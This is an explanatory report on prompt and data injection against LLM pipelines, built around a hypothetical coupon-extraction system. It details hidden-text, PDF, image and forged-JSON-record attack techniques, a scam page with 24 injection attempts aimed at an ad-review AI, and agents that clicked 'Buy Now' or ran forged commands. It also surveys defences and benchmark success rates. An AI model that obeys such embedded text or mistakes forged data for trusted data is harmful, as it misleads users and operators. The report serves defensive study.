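A cleaning program can remove hidden elements before a page is converted to plain text. Conversion discards the styling, so a program can't tell afterwards which sentences were white. The test pipeline in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026) has an optional step that neutralises off-screen text and risky attributes, and another that strips invisible characters and standardises unusual ones.

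Conversion can also change how a model responds to text that gets through. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of the injections they had found on the web and asked 13 models to summarise the affected pages in four formats. The models followed the injected instruction in 3.9% of runs with plain text, but in only 1.1% with either the page's code or a structured snapshot of the page as a browser renders it. The researchers attribute this to code and snapshots keeping clues about what is hidden, while plain text presents the instruction as normal content.

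The full server response, including headers, gave the lowest rate at 0.2%, but this makes it look safer than it is, since about a quarter of those runs failed, largely because the input was too long for the model. The plain-text figure may understate the danger of injections that reach the model, since text in a header or comment would normally be removed before the model saw the page.

### PDFs and images

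A PDF can contain two versions of the same text. Instructions draw the letters on the page, while codes and tables let software recover the characters for searching, copying and reading aloud. The PDF standard doesn't require the two versions to match. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) identifies 25 ways to make the versions differ and tests these methods on 16 PDF programs and seven commercial AI services.

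Some methods resemble hidden text on a web page, such as letters in the background colour, letters beyond the edge of the page or a drawing mode that paints nothing. Others leave the text visible but change what software extracts. A file can display the word "SAFE" while supplying "FRAUD" as the replacement text. It can also store a table's columns in an order that makes an extractor join the wrong cells. In a coupon brochure, this could attach one shop's code to another shop's discount.

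Every service was vulnerable to at least 12 of the 25 methods, and the most exposed was vulnerable to 21. When Liu and Ming removed the trick from each file and repeated the questions 1,260 times, no service gave the attacker's answer. The conversion software mattered more than the model. GPT-5.4 was vulnerable to 21 methods through OpenAI's programming interface but only 17 through Microsoft's Azure. The planted text contained false claims and altered answers rather than orders, so these results show that the text reaches models but don't show whether models would obey instructions delivered the same way.

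Converting each page to an image before the model reads it removes most of the difference between the two versions. Google's Gemini 3 web chat appeared to do this, and none of the 25 methods worked in files of up to 80 pages. When the attack was on the last page of a 120-page file, 21 worked. Liu and Ming suspect that the service had switched to text extraction to save money. The user got no notice of a change. A company that tests its pipeline only with short documents could miss such a switch.

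Converting a PDF to plain text also destroys evidence that a sentence was hidden. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) points out that a hidden sentence is often suspicious because of how it got into the text, not what it says. If the extractor discards positions, colours and drawing modes, a later security check has only the words to examine.

An attacker's instructions in an image can reach the model by two routes. OCR software may turn lettering in the picture into text for the model, or the model may read the picture directly. If a pipeline gives the model both the OCR text and the image, as Instacart's does with supermarket flyers, an instruction missed by one route can still reach the model through the other.

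In *Image-based Prompt Injection*, Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in photographs by colouring the letters slightly lighter or darker than the background, aiming to make them too faint for people to notice but clear enough for the model to read. The most successful concealed version worked 64% of the time. In a separate test with bright purple letters, the smallest size never worked, while letters three times as large worked in 38% of 800 attempts. The researchers tested only GPT-4-turbo, now an old model, and sent it the picture without a prompt of their own. A coupon pipeline would also give the model a developer's prompt, so these rates don't transfer to it.

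In *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026) tested four models with twelve font sizes and ten kinds of visual change. They separate whether the model can read the lettering from whether it complies instead of refusing, and an attack succeeds only if both are true. A new model that reads faint text better could therefore be easier to attack, unless its training also makes it better at refusing.

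### A scam page with 24 attempts

The fullest known example of someone combining these carriers is a web page advertising sunglasses with supposed military technology. Unit 42 first reported the page in December 2025 and described it in detail the following March, in *Fooling AI Agents*. It carried made-up customer comments and a button offering a fake special discount. Clicking the button revealed a second one that sent the visitor to a shop on another domain.

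The hidden text targeted an AI system that reviews advertisements before a platform runs them. It imitated new system instructions, claimed that a compliance team had already checked the advertisement, and repeated a verdict of approval. Unit 42 counted 24 injection attempts on the page. The attacker had labelled the methods in the code with layer numbers and short descriptions.

Many of the attempts delivered the same message in several ways. Some text had zero size, no opacity or a position far off the screen, so people couldn't see it but a simple extractor could still collect it. Other copies were in attributes or inside an SVG image, which is a picture written as code. A script decoded another copy after a delay and added it to the page, so a scanner that examined only the original code, or stopped too early, would have missed it. The script also drew text on a canvas, which browsers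 treat as a picture, where OCR might read it.

The attacker also varied the wording, apparently to get past filters that search for known phrases. The page used invisible characters, lookalike letters and several layers of encoding. The attacker split some commands across separate elements, which an extractor would rejoin, and translated others into languages including French, Chinese, Russian and Hebrew. In one case, the attacker tried to close the reviewer's data format early and add a new field reporting that the advertisement had passed.

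The variety suggests that the attacker didn't know how the reviewing system converted pages and tried to cover every likely method, since only one copy had to get through. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed success against an ad checker in real use. The visible part of the page would also be a problem for a system that collects coupons, because a model that ignored all 24 attempts could still record the fake discount as a genuine offer.

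### One sentence in the coupon pipeline

Suppose the owner of a coupon site lists a 20% offer from Harlow Boots. Below it, in white letters, the owner adds a sentence asking any AI reader to call the offer the best of the season and include a certain web address in the description.

The *discover* stage put this site on the list months ago because its codes worked, and nobody reviews that choice when a page changes. In the *fetch* stage, a program downloads the page's HTML, including the white sentence. An employee who opened the page in a browser would see a blank line.

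The *convert* stage strips the tags and styling. It also removes any copy of the sentence that the owner placed in a comment, but the white sentence remains as plain text between the discount and the expiry date.

In the *extract* stage, the model receives the prompt, the schema and the page text together. A good model will most likely leave the sentence out of the description. But a model may also obey the sentence and write a description with the praise and the address. Or it may copy the sentence into the description without obeying it, because the developer asked for a description of the offer and the sentence was in the text.

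The *translate and categorise* stage gives the sentence another chance to influence a model. Even if the model only translates it, a filter looking for English phrases won't recognise the Polish version. At the *store* stage, the record passes the format checks because it has a valid date, a discount between 0 and 100 and a description of reasonable length.

In the *use* stage, shoppers may see the address on the company's own website. Another model, which may have tools the extraction model lacked, may also read the description, perhaps to write a weekly newsletter. The sentence then becomes part of a prompt again. Security researchers call this a stored injection because the attack text stays in an internal database until another system reads it.

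## How can a page corrupt records without giving an instruction?

The owner of a coupon site can get a false offer into a company's database without giving the model any instructions, by publishing the offer and waiting for the pipeline to copy it. A page's author can also choose wording that changes how a model ranks an offer, or imitate the layout of a data file so that a model detects a record where none exists. Defences against instruction injection do little to stop these attacks, because the model is still doing the task the developer gave it.

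### A false offer, copied correctly

Suppose a coupon site lists the code WALK20 as 60% off at Harlow Boots until the end of next year, but the shop's real offer is 20% off until December. The model extracts the discount and expiry date as the developer asked, so it records 60 and the later date. Both values fit their typed fields and match the page. The error comes from false content on the page, not from an added instruction, so a filter that searches for commands will not catch it.

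People falsify different fields for different reasons. A large false discount attracts clicks. A false expiry date in the past can make the pipeline drop a competitor's working code, and a familiar merchant name can make an unknown shop's offer look reputable.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) acknowledges that filters screening an agent's input struggle to catch injections written as plausible business messages, which attackers increasingly use. Detecting one is as hard as detecting a lie, and the filter often lacks the context needed to judge it. A false coupon is even harder for such a filter to catch because it contains no request.

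Scammers have exploited this weakness in Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above Google's search results. According to OECD's *Google AI Overviews Directs Users to Scam Phone Numbers* (2025), the summaries repeatedly showed fraudulent customer-service numbers, and people who called them lost money. Tom's Guide's *I almost got scammed by AI Overviews* explains that the scammers post a false number beside the name of a bank or airline on many obscure websites, forums and comment sections. Each is a valid phone number, so a format check would accept it. The repetition also makes the false claim look well supported to any system that checks facts by counting the pages that agree.

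A single page can corrupt records when few others cover the subject. In February 2026, a journalist published a made-up blog post about hot-dog eating, and ChatGPT and Gemini repeated it as fact, according to the OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026). Harpreet Chatha, a search consultant quoted in Futurism, describes a commercial version in which a company publishes an article on the year's best waterproof shoes, puts its own brand first and waits for AI tools to cite it.

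Many false discounts come from ordinary shops. In November 2025, consumer authorities in 25 European countries checked the Black Friday and Cyber Monday sales of 314 online traders. The European Commission's *EU check reveals misleading sales practices online* (2026) reports that 30% of the traders based their discounts on the wrong price. EU rules require a discount to be measured against the lowest price of the previous 30 days. If a shop sold boots for €80 last week and now advertises them as "was €100, now €80", a pipeline will record a discount of €20 instead of zero. Checking the record against the merchant's own page would not reveal the error. RTÉ reported that the same inspectors found almost 20% of traders using pressure tactics, such as countdown timers or claims of low stock, and that more than half of these were misleading.

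The size of an invented discount may not reveal that it's fake either. SimplyCodes' *State of Coupon Codes 2026* (2026), again a vendor's own data, reports a median best discount of 15%, so a made-up 20% offer doesn't look unusual.

### Wording that changes a model's choice

Persuasive wording matters when the model has to choose, for example, which category suits an offer, which of two conflicting offers to keep, or which ten offers to put in a newsletter. It has little effect when the model only copies a code or a date.

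Researchers have mostly studied such choices with AI shopping agents. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that showed an agent eight products in two rows of four. For each of eight product categories, they generated 500 versions of the page, randomly changing the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and labels. Because the changes were random, they must have caused any consistent difference in what the agent bought.

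They analysed the choices with a standard model from economics. Each product *j* gets a score *U*ⱼ, which adds up the effects of its price, rating, position and labels, and the probability that the agent chooses it is

P(*j*) = exp(*U*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*U*ₖ)

where the sum covers all eight products. An "Overall Pick" label, which marks a product as the shop's recommendation, added 1.06 to the score when Claude Sonnet 4 was the buyer. That multiplies the odds of a purchase by exp(1.06), or about 2.9. A product with a 10% chance of being chosen, which means odds of 1 to 9, rises to 24.3%. The same label raised a 10% chance to 19.9% with GPT-4.1 and 42.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A "Sponsored" label lowered it slightly with all three models.

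In the mock shop, the platform awards the labels, so sellers can't add their own. But a coupon site controls its whole page, so it can print any badge beside any offer and leave out the word "sponsored".

Allouah and colleagues also tested how much a seller can gain by changing only the product description. They recorded an agent's purchases over 200 trials, then gave a second model the sales figures and asked it to rewrite one product's description without inventing features. When they repeated the trials with the new description, the product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Market share did not change significantly in three quarters of the combinations of product category and buying agent, while the largest gain was 23.6 points, for a phone cover.

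Giving agents structured data doesn't remove these preferences. When Allouah and colleagues replaced the web page with a ranked list in JSON, a common text format for data, the agents still favoured certain positions and the "Overall Pick" label. Telling them to ignore position made little difference.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, put a price on individual sentences. They showed a model two products with the same price, rating and specifications, and added one sentence to the description of one of them. Then they raised that product's price in steps up to 26% and recorded the point at which the model chose it only half the time. If *S*(*g*) is the share of trials in which the model still chooses the product at a premium of *g*, the sentence is worth

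min { *g* : *S*(*g*) ≤ ½ }

The researchers balanced the order of the two products because the models tended to pick whichever came first. The study covered 113,472 trials with seven models. The table shows how much more a pair of headphones could cost before three of the models stopped choosing it.

| Sentence added | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 customers chose it | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0% |
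| Best-seller, over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% |
| Number one best-seller, over 100,000 customers | 21.4% | 8.0% | 15.1% |
| Recommended by audio experts | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% |
| Only a few left in stock | 1.6% | 0% | 0% |

A test that only compared products at equal prices would have missed most of these differences. With GPT-4o, the model that received the full set of sentences, six sentences won at least 95% of trials at equal prices but were worth between 1.6% and 21.4%. The relevance of a recommendation also affected GPT-4o's choices. An endorsement by audio experts was worth 1.9% on a coffee machine, while one that suited the product was worth 21.6%.

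Suppose the GPT-4o figure for 10,000 customers also applied to coupons, and Harlow Boots offers 20% off a £100 pair. A rival selling a similar pair for £100 could offer only about 10% off, add the best-seller sentence and have roughly the same chance of being chosen. Both shops' discount fields would be accurate, and the only error would be in the ranking.

The figures are rough. Each product category had only six pairs of products, rephrasing the task moved the larger values by up to eight points, and GPT-4o is now an old model. The premium also depends on how sensitive a model is to price. Amazon's Nova Micro kept choosing some products at more than double the price, largely because price barely affected its choices. A company would therefore have to measure the premium for the model it uses.

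A sales pitch may sway an agent more on coupons than on headphones, because coupons rarely come with ratings that could outweigh it. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) reports experiments that altered shopping pages before an agent saw them. Simple nudges dominated when price and ratings gave the agent no basis for choosing. Warnings in the prompt are a weak remedy. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) tested software tool descriptions containing praise that makes no checkable claim, and a warning changed the behaviour of only one model in five.

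Buecheler and colleagues treated every added sentence as true, but a dishonest seller can falsely claim 100,000 customers at no cost. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) show what happens when sellers exaggerate and buyers can't check. They took ten real data-collection tools for Amazon and ten for Instagram, and ran each one in advance to learn which questions it could answer. An AI agent then wrote each tool's description with the sole aim of getting that tool selected more often. The buyers were agents running Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both 2026 models, and they saw only the descriptions.

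Over twenty rounds, the sellers claimed more and more in their tool descriptions, including data that the tools usually failed to return. With four of the five seller models, the exaggeration stayed mild and buyers still found suitable tools. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the sellers copied one another's claims until the descriptions were nearly alike. The buyers then took whichever tool came first 61–79% of the time. On Amazon, the share of buyers' questions that were answered fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the 28% expected from random choice. On Instagram, it fell from 77% to 40%.

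Nobody had told the sellers to lie, and adding one sentence that asked for accurate claims kept the Gemini sellers' exaggeration mild. A marketplace that controls its sellers' prompts can add such a sentence, but a coupon pipeline doesn't control how thousands of sites write their offers, and many of those sites have the same incentive. None of these experiments measured how models sort offers into categories, so the effect of wording on that step is unknown.

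### A record that isn't there

Data injection is a form of indirect prompt injection in which the model mistakes an outsider's text for trusted data. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains it by dividing the data a model reads into trusted and untrusted data. Trusted data comes from the software itself, such as the sender field that an email service attaches to a message. Untrusted data is anything an outsider can write, such as the body of that message.

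Write *T* for the trusted data, *U* for the untrusted data and *A* for the attacker's text. As before, *M* is the model's output and *I* the developer's instruction. The attack succeeds when

*M*(*I*, *T*, *U*[*A*]) ≈ *M*(*I*, *T* + *A*, *U*)

The attacker has written only in the untrusted part of the input, but the model answers as though the software had supplied the text. The attack doesn't change the instruction *I*, so an agent asked who sent an email still answers that question, but gives the wrong name.

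Choi and colleagues mention separate work that uses "data injection" more loosely, for applicants who hide invented experience in their CVs. A model that accepts such a CV as true is not mistaken about who wrote it, so for a content pipeline the invented experience is just a false statement on a page.

The attack works through punctuation. JSON puts field names and text values in quotation marks and encloses each record in braces. When a value contains a quotation mark, the software escapes it by putting a backslash in front of it. A parser always treats the escaped mark as ordinary text. Escaping and similar measures protect conventional programs well, because an attacker can't break out of a field without producing the exact character that ends it.

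A language model estimates where one record ends and the next begins from how the text looks, instead of applying JSON's escaping rule, so it can still mistake an escaped quotation mark for a boundary. When the attackers' text used escaped marks, GPT-5.2 returned the false data in 41.8% of attempts. The rate was 43.3% with curly quotation marks, which no JSON parser accepts as boundaries, and 38.8% with dollar signs in place of quotation marks.

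For fake data to succeed, a convincing overall structure mattered more than the right characters. Choi and colleagues compared complete fake records with loose fake fields that didn't form a valid record. Across six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the complete records succeeded in 31.3–43.3% of attempts and the loose fields in 11.8–20.0%. The test data included emails, calendar entries and GitHub comments. Some questions asked for one value, such as the author of the first comment, and others asked about the whole list, such as how many events it contained.

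On web page data, attack success rates ranged from 33.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to 100% for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini. These tests used the compact page summaries that browsing agents work from, which give every button and piece of text a number. The attacker's text imitated a button and reused the number of a real one. The software doesn't escape page text in these summaries, so the attacker could copy the real punctuation exactly. A pipeline that converts pages to plain text has no numbered buttons to imitate, so the 100% figure doesn't apply to it. All six models date from 2025, and results for newer ones may differ.

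The researchers also carried out the attack on real products. They put a fake "Read More" button in a product review and gave it the same number as the shop's "Buy Now" button. When asked to summarise the reviews, Claude in Chrome tried to open the rest of the text and clicked "Buy Now" instead. It asked the user for permission first, but the message didn't identify the button. In another demonstration, a GitHub comment contained a second comment, forged to look like it came from a project maintainer, and three coding agents ran the command it recommended. Claude Code asked the user for approval, but its request repeated the false claim that the maintainer had suggested the command.

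### What stopped the attack and what didn't

To test defences, Choi and colleagues ran 108 data injection attacks and 935 instruction injection attacks against an agent based on GPT-5.2. They used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks for agents. Instruction injection succeeded in at most 0.7% of attempts with any defence and only 0.2% with none, so the model's own training had already made it resistant to these attacks. Data injection succeeded much more often.

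| Defence | How it works | Success of data injection |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | A classifier screens incoming text for injections | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | A second model checks that each action fits the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | The agent makes its plan before it reads outside data | 40.7% |
| Random field names | Software adds an unpredictable suffix to each field name | 28.7% |
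| CaMeL, no policy | A quarantined model without tools reads the outside data | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal | CaMeL also tracks where data came from and restricts its use | 23.1% |
| Progent | Rules limit what each tool call may do | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict | CaMeL also tracks indirect influence between pieces of data | 0% |

The classifier caught about a third of the instruction injections and none of the 108 data injections, which contain no commands to detect. AlignmentCheck looks for actions that don't fit the user's request, but the agent was still working on that request. AlignmentCheck referred 14 attacks to a human and gave the right reason for only one.

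A quarantined model is a common defense against instruction injection, because a model without tools can't carry out an attacker's instructions. Here it only halved the attack's success rate, because the quarantined model misread the data and the main agent then acted on the wrong value. CaMeL's normal version did little better, partly because a programming error dropped the labels marking outside data.

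Strict tracking stopped every attack, but the agent then completed only 36.5% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% without a defence. Strict tracking would work even less well for coupons, because every discount and expiry date in the database comes from outside. A rule that kept outside data out of the final answer would leave nothing to publish.

Random field names interfere much less with the agent's work, and it still completed 83.3% of its tasks. The software might rename "merchant" to "merchant" plus six random characters and tell the model to trust only names with that ending. In the separate tests on JSON, this reduced successful attacks to 3.0% or less. Removing quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from untrusted text worked about as well on JSON, but it also damaged web addresses and other legitimate content, and accuracy on harmless questions fell from 81–85%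 to 68–72%.

### A forged coupon from Harlow Boots

Suppose a little-known sock shop submits an offer to a coupon site. The description begins with an ordinary sentence about socks, followed by text laid out like the end of one record and the start of another. The second record lists Harlow Boots as the merchant, a discount of 70 and the attacker's web address. The extraction model copies all of this text into the description field.

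The database now holds one record from the sock shop. Later, another model receives fifty records in JSON to write a newsletter about the best offers. The software has escaped the punctuation in the description, so any parser would count fifty records, but the model may interpret part of the description as a fifty-first record with the largest discount.

Provenance labels, which show where each record came from, wouldn't necessarily help. The database's own labels are reliable, but the software writes them into the prompt as ordinary text, so an attacker can include a label in the forged record that names a trusted source.

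Random field names may not help much either. In the AgentDojo tests, most attacks that succeeded despite this defence added a false item to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as an extra payment in an account history it had to total. The agent included the item even though its field names lacked the random suffix. Choosing the best coupons from a list is a similar task.

An attacker can also use this trick at the extraction stage, when a model lists all the coupons on a page. It is useful to a commenter or advertiser who controls one box on someone else's page. The site's owner doesn't need it, because they can publish a false Harlow Boots offer themselves.

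### How far the threat model fits a batch pipeline

Choi and colleagues assume an attacker who can write to outside content but can't change the agent, its tools or its prompt. Contributors to coupon sites are in the same position. The attack also requires a mix of values from the pipeline's own software and text from strangers, which a pipeline creates when it sends stored records to another model.

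The assumption that the attacker knows the data format is less likely to hold for a company's private overnight job. Choi and colleagues recovered formats by reading open-source code, watching what an agent displayed, taking apart programs on their own computers or tricking a model into revealing its context. A private job offers few of these opportunities. An attacker could still guess, because JSON is common, approximate punctuation works, and names such as "merchant" and "discount" are obvious choices. It is unclear how much a wrong guess would reduce the chance of success, since the JSON tests changed the field names only when a prompt also told the model which names to trust. If the company publishes its coupons, the attacker can see whether an attempt worked and try again.

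The most dramatic demonstrated attacks don't work on a model that reads a page once and has no tools, because it can't click a button, run a command or be misled about which tools it has already used. But a forged record can still appear in its output. If the same company lets an agent browse coupon sites and click to reveal hidden codes, the fake-button attack applies to that agent.

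## How often do attacks succeed, and how can an organisation measure its own exposure?

The best current models ignore nearly all the instructions that strangers leave in web pages. Published attack success rates still vary widely, even for a single model. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, introduced in July 2026, they range from 0% to 91%, depending on who wrote the attacks, how many attempts the attacker had and which extra protections were active. A company that collects coupons has to work out which of these conditions resemble its own, then test its own pipeline.

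### Injections taken from real websites

The test by Khodayari and colleagues comes closest to what a coupon pipeline encounters by chance, because its attack text came from live websites. In 5,200 runs, 13 models summarised pages containing 100 of these injections, in four formats. The researchers read every answer and recorded whether the model had followed the injected text and whether it had pointed the text out.

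| Page format | Model followed the injection | Run failed | Followed, leaving out failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| Page code (HTML) | 1.1% | 20.3% | 1.4% |
| Snapshot of the rendered page | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| Full server response | 0.2% | 25.8% | 0.3% |

Runs that failed, mostly because the page was too long for the model, counted as unsuccessful attacks. Excluding them changes the rates only a little. This correction is probably too small, because the small models failed most often on long inputs and were also the most likely to obey an attack's instructions. A company that moves to a model with a longer context window will see fewer errors and may see more successful attacks.

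On plain text, the small models followed 8.0% of the injections, compared with 2.4–3.4% for the other groups. Across all formats, the small models followed injections in 4.2% of runs, the large ones in 1.2%, and the medium and closed-source ones in 0.6%. Closed-source models flagged the injection in about a quarter of their runs, and small models in fewer than one in twenty. In six runs a model flagged the injection but still followed it, for example by switching to German, so a warning in a model's output doesn't prove that the rest of the record is sound.

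Nobody had tuned these injections to the models in the test, and many were jokes or notices to scrapers. The test also asked for free-form summaries, whereas coupon extraction fills a schema with six fields. The schema gives a model less room to follow odd requests, so an extractor might do somewhat better than these figures.

### Attacks that people wrote to succeed

AI companies publish test results for new models in documents called system cards. Those from Anthropic and OpenAI include results on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, which grew out of a public competition. Participants wrote injections against leading models, and Gray Swan kept those that worked on several of them. The attacks try to make an agent steal data, destroy files, compromise a system or spend money. The main score is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. The paper describing the competition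 (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so some of the companies under test helped create the competition.

Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 reports an attack success rate of 0.2% on one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts, without any injection-specific protection. For GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's most capable model, the rates were 3.1% and 20.0%. Gray Swan later enlarged the benchmark from 1,130 attacks to about 1,800. On the larger set, Opus 5's rate within 15 attempts rose to 4.8%, according to Anthropic's September system card for its newer model, Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-5.6 Sol's rose to 27.0%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Test conditions also changed slightly, but a low success rate on an older set of attacks is clearly weak evidence of how a model will perform against newer ones.

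The table shows results on the enlarged benchmark.

| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts | Protection against injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | None beyond the model's training |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% | None beyond the model's training |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 6.5% | None beyond the model's training |
| GPT-6 Astra | Shown only in a chart | 8.5% | OpenAI's safeguards were on |
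| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Shown only in a chart | 9.2% | Public version, which may include safeguards |

Most successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came in tasks where the model operates a computer through its screen. The success rate within 15 attempts was 4.1% for those tasks, compared with 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for tool use. A pipeline that downloads pages and passes them to a model most closely resembles tool use, which is encouraging. But the scores in the table count only serious harm, so they don't cover cases where a model that wouldn't leak a customer list might still follow an attacker's instruction to call an offer the best of the season.

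Gray Swan launched a public tracker of such results in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, with attack success rates of 2.3% and 2.5% within 15 attacks, and that Anthropic's models were close behind. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had a rate of 1.0% in September, so either the attacks or the Anthropic models must have changed since then, and the two sets of figures can't be ranked together.

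In OpenAI's own test, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, counted per query, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. The attacks come from an automated attacker described in OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026). OpenAI built the attacker partly because its latest models had reached the top of the usual robustness tests. It also trains its models against this attacker, so they may well resist it better than they would a new one. Gray Swan's 8.5% is therefore the more useful figure.

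### One attempt and many

If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, the same formula as for a list of sources. For GPT-5.6 Sol in July, *p* was 3.1%, so the formula gives a 38% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts. Gray Swan measured 20.0%. The formula's estimate is too high because many different attacks work in some scenarios and almost none work in others, so an attacker who has failed ten times in one scenario will probably fail again. In an older result reported by VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 through a screen interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th, with no safeguards. If those attempts had been independent, at least one success by the 200th would have been practically certain.

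Anthropic argues that real attackers seldom get many attempts, because they don't know the system they are attacking and repeated tries raise the risk of detection. This is less true of a coupon pipeline, which visits the same site every day. If the company publishes its coupons, the site's owner can see how the pipeline handled the previous day's text. That owner has 365 attempts a year, so the figures for repeated attempts are a better guide to the risk from a patient attacker.

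### The same model with and without safeguards

Anthropic adds two protections around its models in some products. Probes inspect incoming material, such as a web page, and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. A classifier inspects each action the model is about to take and blocks dangerous ones. Auto mode combines both. The table gives results for Opus 5 with extended reasoning on, as a share of all attempts.

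| Test of Opus 5 | Without these safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing, 129 scenarios (July) | 3.70% | 0%, with auto mode |
| Operating a computer, 14 scenarios (September) | 0.18% | 0.18%, with probes |
| Coding, earlier automated attacker, 40 scenarios (September) | 2.68% | 0.39%, with probes |
| Coding, stronger automated attacker, 40 scenarios (September) | 90.93% | 18.21%, with probes |

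The zero in the browsing row is the most quoted result. Professional attackers prepared 129 scenarios, Anthropic allowed ten attempts at each, and auto mode stopped all 1,290 attempts. Without safeguards, attackers succeeded at least once in 11 scenarios. Results were similar for Fable 5.1 in September, when 2.64% of attempts across 110 scenarios succeeded against the model alone and none succeeded with auto mode. The attackers had developed the September material against an older model, Opus 4.7, and nobody adapted it to Fable 5.1.

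The coding rows come from Shade, a Gray Swan attack program that improves through practice and had 200 attempts at each scenario. Gray Swan trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. It succeeded against Opus 5 at least once in each of the 40 scenarios, even with probes. Anthropic calls this a stress test rather than a forecast, because the program had practised on the same scenarios it then attacked. Few attackers can practise on a copy of a company's private pipeline. But the result shows that successful wording exists for nearly every scenario, even where ordinary attempts almost always fail.

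A pipeline developer can't assume that the figures in the right-hand column apply to their own system. Anthropic measured the browsing result inside Claude Cowork, its product for office tasks, and a program that calls a model directly runs outside that product. The half of auto mode that blocks actions would also be of no use in an extraction step, since a model without tools takes no actions.

### When another model answers

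A request sent to one model may be answered by another, which complicates the September results for anyone who buys model access. Fable 5.1 has classifiers that check for hazardous requests in cybersecurity and biology, and when one flags a request, an older model answers instead. In the test with the stronger coding attacker, the attack success rate for Fable 5.1 was 56.87%, but every successful attack went through the older model, Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 itself answered 2,826 requests, and none of those attacks worked.

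Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that requests blocked in Fable 5.2 still go to older models, though Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1 in early testing. Few coupon pages would trigger a cybersecurity classifier, but one containing attack text might if the text mentions commands or passwords. The weaker model would then read a page that needed the stronger one. A company should therefore log which model produced each answer.

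### Nearly solved, or never solvable?

Opus 5's results led some people to think prompt injection was almost solved. The Decoder ran the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, though the article explains that the zero result depends on auto mode. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, quoted in Willison (2026), was more excited by the model's resistance to injection than by its other scores and called it "very hard to prompt inject successfully". But according to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued much the same that month.

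The optimists and the pessimists can both be right, because attacks can rarely succeed even when no one can guarantee that they will fail. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a case from August 2026 involving a test that Anthropic commissioned of auto mode in Claude Code, its programming agent. An outside firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and found an attack success rate of 0.00%. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed a new attack and succeeded roughly 60–80% of the time, on a small sample. The 0.00% was accurate for the 72 scenarios tested, which did not include Rehberger's attack.

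PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* supports the same conclusion, though PromptArmor has more of a commercial interest because it sells AI security services. The benchmark attacks models during long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor describes it as the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. Gray Swan's tracker now lists successes against Carbon too, so two groups have successfully attacked one of the models with the best scores.

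Using a leading model nearly solves the problem of the jokes, copyright notices and copied phrases that make up most injections on the open web. The case for optimism is much weaker against someone who studies one company's pipeline and keeps trying. No published figure comes from an attack on a batch pipeline of this kind, since the benchmarks and Rehberger's attack both involve agents that have tools.

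### Why a bulk pipeline may not share the best scores

A company that reads hundreds of thousands of pages a month has a strong reason to use a small, cheap model, but the best scores mostly belong to expensive ones. OpenAI sold GPT-5.6 in three variants. In July, attacks on Sol, the most capable, succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time, compared with 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. The next generation also shows a gap. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's figure for GPT-6 Sol, which means the model failed on 2.87% of queries. That is nearly 14 times the 0.21% failure rate of its sibling, GPT-6 Astra.

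Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can be cheaper still in bulk because there is no fee per request. Several are far easier to attack. In Gray Swan's tracker, attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded within 15 attempts 94.3% of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* cites the same tracker's figure of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A company that hosts such a model itself also has to supply its own safeguards.

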